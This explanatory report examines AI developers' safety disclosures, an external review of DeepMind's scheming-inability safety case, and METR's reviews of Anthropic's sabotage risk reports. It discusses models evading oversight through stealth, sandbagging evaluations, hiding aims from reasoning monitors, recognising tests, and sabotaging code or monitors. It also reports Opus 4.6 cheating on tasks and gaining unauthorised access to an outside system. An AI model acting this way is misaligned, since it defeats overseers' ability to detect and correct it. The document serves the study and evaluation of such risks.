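Readers could not have judged the danger from four of the seven models, because Meta gave no figures and DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI reported no tests for it. The other three companies look much better in this comparison, but it mainly shows how much each company wrote.

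*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as the number of questions, how the answers were graded and how human experts performed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before the standard, so they could not have followed it.

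Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at least partly met, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Companies could fill many of the other gaps by copying each other. For example, Google gave margins of error for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

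### Why a complete card can still leave its conclusion untestable

A disclosure score measures whether a developer has written something specific under each heading. How informative a card is depends on whether the developer would have written something different if the model had been dangerous. For example, the Index team gives a company a point for publishing its risk thresholds, but doesn't judge whether they are strict enough. It also generally gives a point to a company that says a contract prevents it from disclosing something. That is reasonable in a measure of openness, but the reader learns no more about the risk.

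A model card might fill in every heading by reporting that the model scored 62% on a 33-question test for biological weapons risk and falls below the threshold of "significant help to a beginner". The reader still couldn't tell whether 62% is a high score, or whether 90% would have led to a different conclusion.

The score in this example is invented, but Anthropic did test Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues object that readers can't tell from the description whether the questions require facts that anyone could look up or the planning that an attacker would need. Anthropic could have cleared up much of this by publishing one sample question.

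### What a reader would need to check each kind of claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research has its standards of evidence backwards. Researchers often release their code, model and test data to support a routine claim about image recognition, but may publish only a summary to support a claim that a frontier model is safe enough to release. The paper generalises when it lists what is usually missing, but the audits support much of that list.

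A capability claim states what a model can or can't do. To check it, a reader needs the test questions or a fair sample of them, the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and a human score for comparison. The testing conditions and sample questions are usually missing, which can make a result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer, suggesting no progress. The test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used, but readers had no way to know that this choice hid the improvement.

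Comparisons with human scores can matter just as much. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its report showed progress but not how dangerous the new model might be. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

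To check a claim about a threshold, a reader also needs to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Ideally, the developer would decide this before the test and explain the choice. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that developers almost never publish the reasoning behind a threshold. Without that reasoning, a reader can't tell whether the developer changed the threshold after seeing the score.

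Suppose a developer says its safeguards stop 99% of jailbreaks. The figure depends on which jailbreaks the testers tried, what they counted as a refusal and which version of the model they used. Developers usually keep the jailbreaks secret and leave out the grading rules. If the testers tried only old, widely known jailbreaks, the figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Only three of the 13 companies in the Index published any test of how well their safeguards work, and none made such a test reproducible.

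The strength of a red-team claim depends on the skill of the people who attacked the system. "Outside experts found no serious weakness" could describe two people working for an afternoon or twenty working for a month. A reader needs to know who the testers were, how long they had, what access they got and what would have counted as a serious weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and say little about their methods, though testers such as METR sometimes publish more themselves.

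A residual-risk claim, such as "the remaining risk is low", is the hardest to check because it depends on all the others. A reader who is 90% sure of each of four independent claims should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). The reader also needs to know which routes to harm the developer considered, what it means by "low" and who made the judgement. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the method is typically vague and the testers are internal.

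Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. Authors would list every safety claim and publish the evidence for it, or show the evidence to a confidential panel if publication would be dangerous. If they could not show the evidence to anyone, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. The rule would not apply to system cards. If it did, developers could no longer justify a release with evidence that no outsider had seen.

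### From a test result to a release

A passage on cyberattacks in a system card from September 2026 illustrates how many steps a reader has to take on trust. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat an earlier model, Mythos 5, across its internal tests. Mythos 5.1 also did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ones called ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic concludes that the pair have the "strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". To get from these results to the view that release was safe enough, a reader has to accept six things:

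1. The scores are close to the best that the models can do. Anthropic's staff ran the internal tests, and an attacker with better tools or more attempts might get more out of the same model.
2. The tests predict success in real attacks. A hospital or bank has staff who may notice an intruder and respond, and a test may not reproduce this.
3. A comparison with earlier models is a good guide to the danger. The passage ranks the models but names no score at which Anthropic would have held one back. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic tracked cyber capabilities without a formal threshold for them.
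4. Safeguards will keep the most dangerous abilities away from the public. When Anthropic introduced this family of models in June, it released Fable 5 for general use, with added safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 off the open market. The cyber scores do not show how often such safeguards fail.
5. The models behave in use as they do in tests. Just before this passage, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cyber evaluations.
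6. The benefits justify the risk that remains. No test result can settle this, and the company that makes the judgement also earns the revenue.

Readers still learn from the passage that the danger from misuse has probably grown, which a company trying only to reassure the public would have played down. But strong cyber capabilities are also a selling point to customers who defend networks, so the admission partly serves Anthropic's interest.

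Outsiders had trouble checking the June models directly. They could not test Mythos 5 at all. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Most testers used Anthropic's API, where flagged requests were refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that these testers had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let the older model answer.

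### An outside analysis of one card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged the documents rather than the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use.

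Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic published bad news about Mythos 5 but placed it "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Simula considers this placement the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows.

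The summary does not make clear how often the older versions compromised such tasks, and a sevenfold increase is very different if it starts from one case in a thousand rather than one in ten. But the criticism shows why an audit that counts topics would miss the problem, since it would give the card full marks for reporting the result no matter where it appeared or how few people read that far. At 319 pages, the card was so long that even a reviewer who regularly writes about new cards admits, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, to skipping parts of it.

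Simula also objected that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, and had added a safeguard that weakened the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic has since revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which sends such requests to an older model. Simula found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contaminated tests and about how its models compare with competitors'.

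### Which gaps do the developers' reasons cover?

Developers give three main reasons for withholding detail, each of which justifies only some omissions. Publishing working jailbreaks or test questions about weapons could help attackers. Details of training data and methods could help competitors. And if test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training, which spoils the test.

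| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons questions and answers; working jailbreaks | The number of questions, the human scores, the testers' hours and access |
| Trade secrets | Training data, model design, internal tools | The result that would have crossed a threshold; how often safeguards failed |
| Spoiled tests | The full set of questions | A single sample question; the test settings |

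Developers can often publish part of a sensitive document or test. OpenAI has printed a test question with the dangerous content removed, and Reed and colleagues think that publishing one example from a private test would do little to spoil it. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

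Trade secrets are a stronger excuse for some companies than for others. IBM earned every point in the Index for data, computing power and other resources, but it says its Granite 3 8B model cost only about $10 million, so it probably has less to protect than a frontier developer. The EU's compulsory summaries of training data are a better test, because legislators have already decided that companies can publish them. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

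Some companies disclose little for reasons unrelated to danger or competition. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves for the Index, and only seven agreed, half as many as the year before. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers also suspect that companies fear lawsuits over copyright in their training data and from customers harmed by risks the companies had documented.

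None of these reasons explains why a developer would not say in advance which test result would change its conclusion about a model's safety. Publishing a line like "we will treat the model as dangerous if it beats the average expert on this test" would not help an attacker or reveal the training data or the test questions. But it could require the company to delay a profitable model.

A developer with a good reason for secrecy can still say which tests it ran and who outside the company has seen the results.

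## What happened when outsiders took apart a published safety case?

A safety case sets out each step from the test results to the conclusion, which gives outsiders more to attack than a system card does. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Almost a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the argument as unusually explicit and did not claim that the model was dangerous, but they found gaps too serious for the argument to support a decision to deploy the model.

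### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means working out facts about itself and its surroundings, such as which checks apply to its work, and using them. DeepMind then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. In outline, the reasoning runs:

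1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company from the inside.
2. A company will oversee its AI models at least as closely as it oversees its employees.
3. So a model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. According to the experts DeepMind cites, it would also need situational awareness.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on most tests of stealth and failed most tests of situational awareness.
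5. So the model lacks at least one of the two abilities and could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind considered three kinds of harm from a model working inside the company: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people towards bad decisions. It ran five stealth tests, in which the model had to reach a goal without an overseer catching it. It ran eleven more to see whether the model would notice and remove restrictions on its own work. On eight of those eleven, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 of its attempts.

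The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and DeepMind only needs the model to lack one of the two abilities. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reader is 80% sure the model lacks stealth and 80% sure it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reader can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2²). But the reader also has to believe that severe harm requires both abilities. If the reader is only 70% sure of that, the chance that both parts of the argument hold falls to about 67% (0.7 × 0.96), and even perfect tests of the model's abilities could not raise it above 70%. This helps explain why the reviewers spent so much effort on that claim, which DeepMind had not tested.

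### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, and between them knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents, whereas METR saw unpublished evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

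Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed it with the computer scientist John Rushby. The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers look for doubts, called defeaters, at every step. The developer must then resolve each one, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

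Each reviewer began by reading DeepMind's paper alone and writing down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. The team then examined the scope of the argument, the system it covered, the ways that system could do harm, and the argument's logic and evidence. Finally, they wrote counter-cases, or structured arguments against parts of the safety case.

### An undefined harm and an unclear purpose

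DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm, but it did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This gap was serious because, without a threshold, critics cannot produce a counterexample that DeepMind would have to accept.

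The headline claim was also broader than the argument for it. DeepMind's text is mostly about scheming, which the abstract says the models are "almost certainly incapable" of, but the headline covers any severe harm and omits "almost". Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the safety case depends even more on oversight than it first appears to.

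The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone at Google had used the safety case to make a decision. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments, according to Fortune (2025). DeepMind published the safety case more than a month after the launch. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case in June, but the safety case covered use inside the company, not public release. Google DeepMind's safety framework at the time did include thresholds for models that might undermine human control, so the tests had some official purpose.

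DeepMind partly clarified that purpose in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument for the company's next model, using the same tests. DeepMind explained that it did not yet tie the test results to explicit criteria for what risk is acceptable, because research in this area was still at an early stage.

The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of the reviewers' criticisms are too harsh, since a research paper doesn't need a full hazard register. But then the model card cited a paper that DeepMind never meant as a justification for deploying the model.

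### What counts as the system?

The argument covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, what it could access or who could stop it.

Barrett and colleagues therefore wrote their own description of a typical internal system. It has eleven parts, including the language model, the software that assembles its prompts, its stored memory, its tools, the automatic monitors and the staff who approve or block its actions. They argued that DeepMind had tested only the language model, which is slightly unfair because DeepMind ran the model inside software that let it reason step by step and reflect on its attempts. But most of the other parts were missing from the tests.

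The missing parts matter because they could provide abilities the model lacks. A model that cannot discover how the company monitors it could still learn this if an employee pastes the monitoring rules into its prompt. Memory that persists between sessions could also let the model gather such facts gradually, which a single-session test would never reveal.

DeepMind also limited the safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, so it had lapsed long before the review came out. The reviewers objected that DeepMind based this period on the calendar rather than on anything measurable. Customers want models that plan well, understand people and know their surroundings, but improving those abilities weakens a company's argument that its model cannot scheme.

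### Ways to cause harm that DeepMind did not test

The reviewers next worked out how a model inside Google might cause severe harm. In some scenarios, a misaligned model that helps write Google's software slightly weakens a safety test or a monitor, and a more capable successor later exploits the gap.

Other scenarios need no hidden aim. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to live systems, and the assistant changes some settings. The automatic checks pass and a colleague approves the change. When traffic varies normally, the new settings set off a chain of failures that takes down Google's cloud service for payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers thought this moderately plausible unless Google added further safeguards. Such a model could do this damage without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help. The scenario counts against DeepMind's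 headline claim about severe harm of any kind, but not against the narrower claim about scheming, because the assistant isn't hiding anything.

Safety engineers demand stronger evidence where a failure would be severe, affect many people and be hard to control. Barrett and colleagues concluded that, by all three criteria, DeepMind's case needed the kind of evidence that car and aircraft makers produce for their most dangerous failures. DeepMind had published no assessment of this kind.

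### Twenty defeaters, half of them DeepMind's own

Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one half of the argument, and then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that a model may act too fast for people to follow, that commercial pressure may weaken oversight, and that its human comparison scores came from very few people.

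The most important new objection is that a model might need only stealth or situational awareness, not both, to do harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do harm if its prompt contained the facts it needed. The reviewers also argued that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could manipulate employees into relaxing their oversight. This argument is less convincing, because manipulating people without their noticing is itself a kind of stealth, and people can refuse a request made openly.

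If either ability is enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. The reader who was 80% sure that the model lacks each ability would then be only 64% sure of the combined claim (0.8²), compared with 96% under DeepMind's version.

### Can an accident refute a claim about deliberate harm?

DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm. The company labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short passage asserting that oversight had worked against all but the most skilled employees.

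Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

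Taken literally, DeepMind's claim is false, because CrowdStrike's staff worked under ordinary oversight and caused more than $1 billion in losses. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, so it is a poor example even by the reviewers' own definition. If severe harm means harm to humanity as a whole, DeepMind could reasonably say neither accident qualifies.

DeepMind could also reply that it was talking about sabotage. Engineers make enormous numbers of software changes, and any one that goes badly wrong can cause an accident, but a saboteur has to know in advance which change will do the damage. A saboteur may also leave signs of planning, such as a model's written reasoning, whereas an honest mistake involves no planning to detect.

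However, a colleague who checks code sees the change, not the motive. If an honest mistake can get past the checks, a deliberate copy of it can too. The accidents therefore weaken DeepMind's claim that a model would need top human-level stealth. They don't show that a model with no situational awareness could carry out sabotage, because a saboteur would still have to pick the right mistake.

A third example, which the reviewers mention only briefly in an appendix, fits better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid huge unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades. He wanted to make a profit, not cause damage, but he deliberately deceived the bank for a long time. He knew how its controls worked because he had previously worked in a department that processed trades. This example supports DeepMind's view that situational awareness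 matters. But unless Kerviel was one of the stealthiest people in the world, it undermines the claim about stealth.

### How much did the tests show?

To weigh the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory, which asks how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Barrett and colleagues reached these judgements:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
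|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven.

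An invented example shows how much the number of independent tests matters. Suppose that a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2,048 (2¹¹), but three would multiply them by only 8 (2³). A reader who started at even odds would be 99.95% sure that the model lacks awareness after eleven failures, and 89% sure after three.

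Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support, and two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of those others, models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of attempts.

The number of attempts also limits the evidence. If a model fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that succeeded in 1% of attempts could succeed many times a day if thousands of employees used it, though passing one of these tests falls far short of causing a disaster.

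The reviewers gave no likelihood figures of their own, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. The two people who did the weighing said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

### The three counter-cases

One counter-case is that a model might deliberately do badly on DeepMind's tests to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. Its argument is therefore partly circular. The tests are supposed to show that the model has too little awareness to scheme, but they are trustworthy only if it has too little awareness to recognise a test and fail on purpose. Critics could raise this objection to any test that a model fails, so DeepMind could never fully answer it, but it could have reduced the doubt by using training methods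 that draw out hidden abilities or by examining the model's internal workings.

The reviewers also argued that tests of behaviour alone can never justify a decision with such high stakes. Where a failure could cause severe harm, they wrote, engineers typically have to show that its probability is around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion attempts without a failure. No developer could meet that standard for a frontier model, so the argument counts against using any such model, including DeepMind's, for the most dangerous work. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

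The counter-case about human oversight is the most damaging to DeepMind's argument. DeepMind never specified who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. Models can produce more work than people can read, and many copies of one model may share the same flaw. Reviewers get tired and learn to trust the model. If the model also helps write the software that monitors it, the monitoring is no longer independent. DeepMind had conceded several of these points in its list of defeaters, yet it kept its claim about exceptional stealth, which depends on strong oversight.

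The remaining counter-case is that test results aren't enough without evidence about the company. A model can change after its tests, someone could tamper with the test software, and managers could overrule the safety staff. DeepMind itself had called its test thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and said that readers should take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt". The reviewers thought that a company with a proper process for checking evidence would have caught such weaknesses before relying on the results. This counter-case identifies information that DeepMind did not publish, but doesn't show that its reasoning was wrong.

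The published review contains no reply from Google DeepMind, and no later public response is known. DeepMind had already narrowed the claim five months before the review appeared, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, where it wrote only that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm through sabotage of code, research or decisions. This deals with the complaint about scope, but the claims about oversight and stealth remain.

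### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Someone arguing that a model is safe may notice supporting evidence more readily than evidence against. This confirmation bias is worse when their employer wants to sell the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for this reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Engineers know the problem from older industries. The safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft, for example, suffered from a widespread assumption that the plane was safe anyway.

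Supporters of safety cases reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticize. A developer that only reports test scores and announces a release also has reasons for thinking the scores are good enough, but nobody else can examine those reasons. The reviewers could challenge the claim about ordinary oversight only because DeepMind had written it down.

DeepMind's list of defeaters offers some evidence for both views. Its authors looked for weaknesses and found half of those the reviewers later listed, so writing a safety case did not keep them from seeing objections. But their list left out the objections that one ability might be enough and that the headline was broader than the argument. They also concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating how much risk the known defeaters left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Here, bias may have affected how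 much weight they gave to objections more than whether they saw them.

Barrett and colleagues tried to counter the authors' bias by setting out to show that the system was unsafe, which creates the opposite bias. A reviewer looking for faults will find some in any argument of this length, and Knight Capital's accident may have looked like a better counterexample than it was. The reviewers also had an interest in showing that Assurance 2.0 works, since one of them helped create it. They reported that the method had brought out important concerns, but they did not compare it with an ordinary expert review.

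### What AI safety cases omit

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases more generally, and several of their criticisms apply to DeepMind's. They argue that AI safety cases start too late and often leave out the work that should come before the argument. Safety engineers first list the hazards, or possible sources of harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They try to remove each hazard, reduce the risk from those they can't remove, and record all of this in a hazard log. DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage but published no hazard log or estimates.

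A named person or organisation must then take responsibility for the remaining risk. In Britain, the owner of a risk must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues admit that this rule is awkward for AI. If a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm would seem infinite, and no precaution would be too expensive.

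They also object when authors attach evidence to a claim without explaining how it supports the claim. They found this fault in an AI safety case about cyberattacks, and Barrett and colleagues found it in DeepMind's. For instance, DeepMind claimed that its tests reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and attached the tests as evidence. It did not make the argument readers need, which is that a model that fails the tests would also fail to sabotage Google's code.

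Older industries can't supply everything that AI safety cases lack. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's numerical methods to work poorly on AI models, which are unpredictable and poorly understood, so they accept careful qualitative arguments instead. They also note that frontier AI lacks the agreed standards from which engineers in other industries can derive specific requirements. A developer that wanted to follow established practice would therefore still have to decide for itself how safe its model needed to be.

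### Who could repeat such a review, and how often?

The review took about four person-months. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, that is about $67,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Finding people with the right skills is harder, because a team needs to understand safety engineering, machine learning and the weaknesses of AI tests, and few people know more than one of these fields well. But not everyone has to be an expert in safety cases. For some of the six reviewers, this was their first safety case, and they prepared by studying the method.

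According to Barrett and colleagues, many of the faults that they later worked out in detail were evident from the first reading, at least when they pooled their notes. The team had studied the method only the week before, and its more experienced members found more of the faults. A few experienced people who each spent a day or two on a safety case could therefore probably find many of its main gaps. The first readings also turned up some points that the team never developed, such as that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

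The reviewers spent part of the remaining time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, including the description of the system and the list of ways it could cause harm. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Four person-months were enough for only one round of objections, without a developer response or a second review.

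The review was also slow. It covered Gemini 2.5 Pro but came out after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind had by then revised its safety framework twice since publishing the safety case, most recently ten days before the date on the review. Six people working full time could have done the same review in about three weeks, which might be fast enough to influence a release if the developer shared its argument before the release.

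Reviewing safety cases across the whole industry would take more people. DeepMind's framework covers five areas of risk, including misalignment. If each area needed its own safety case and each review took four person-months, reviewing one model would take 20 person-months. Reviewing three major models a year from each of four developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time, for a single round of objections.

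Outside reviewers would also need access to safety cases. Barrett and colleagues worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, and the laws in California and the EU only require developers to publish summaries.

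## Does access to unpublished evidence change the verdict?

The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct much of what the company had left out. METR has seen far more of the evidence behind Anthropic's reports. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews covering four reports, and each time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low or very low. Access changed METR's view of Anthropic's arguments more than its view of the risk. By asking questions, METR found a wrong answer about how Anthropic had trained a model and a miscounted survey response. Readers of the public text could not have found either error. In its latest review, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold.

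| Report and date of review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review | METR's main objection | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | A check for confidential material; no changes | A model could hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing | Revised the report; METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
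| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Veto and redaction; one point reworded | The model may recognise tests, and the limits of its abilities are uncertain | Revised the report; METR dropped eight issues |
| February 2026 risk report, May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Survey questions, internal review, internal monitoring results | Veto and redaction; neither used | A survey of 16 staff cannot support the claim | Was expected to correct its account of the survey |
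| August 2026 risk report, misalignment section, October 20 | Risk is low | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; neither used | Weaknesses in the method | No change known |
| August 2026 risk report, automated research section, November 5 | Risk is low | Private version of the report, internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | The public version understates how much research has sped up | Promised its own analysis |

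### A wrong answer in the pilot

In its pilot report on sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. A small METR team received the unredacted draft on August 20, 2025, and questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

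METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One assumption concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up.

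Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later used the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, to describe how it was dealing with the problem. The first answer could have been an honest mistake. Anthropic found it because an outsider knew which question to ask and could insist on an answer.

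The correction also strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in writing, where monitors would see it. METR replied that hiding bad aims might be simple enough for a model to do by habit, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. METR still thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

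METR could not check everything it was told. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff, but METR had interviewed only one employee when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It published the checklist's questions but was not free to publish the answers.

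Anthropic made small redactions to the pilot report and marked each one. They covered details such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and confirmed that the marks were accurate, which assured readers that nothing else had been removed. Among the redacted details, METR considered only the estimates of computing power and some of the differences between models material to its assessment, and it agreed that Anthropic should keep them private.

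### Private evidence that cut both ways

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions in the public version to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

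Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more than the redacted passages, and some of the answers settled METR's doubts. For example, METR had asked whether the training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for such incentives but told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then looked over the unscanned tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

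Another answer was harder to interpret. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but also slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

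METR's main concern was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios to look for dangerous goals, and METR expected models to be able to tell that such scenarios were artificial. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Cheating is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's checks had not caught all of it, so they could have missed something worse.

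METR therefore said it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It still accepted that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

That record was not quite as clean as it looked. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incident did not occur in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote. But it shows that incidents can go unnoticed, so the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than the absence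 of any.

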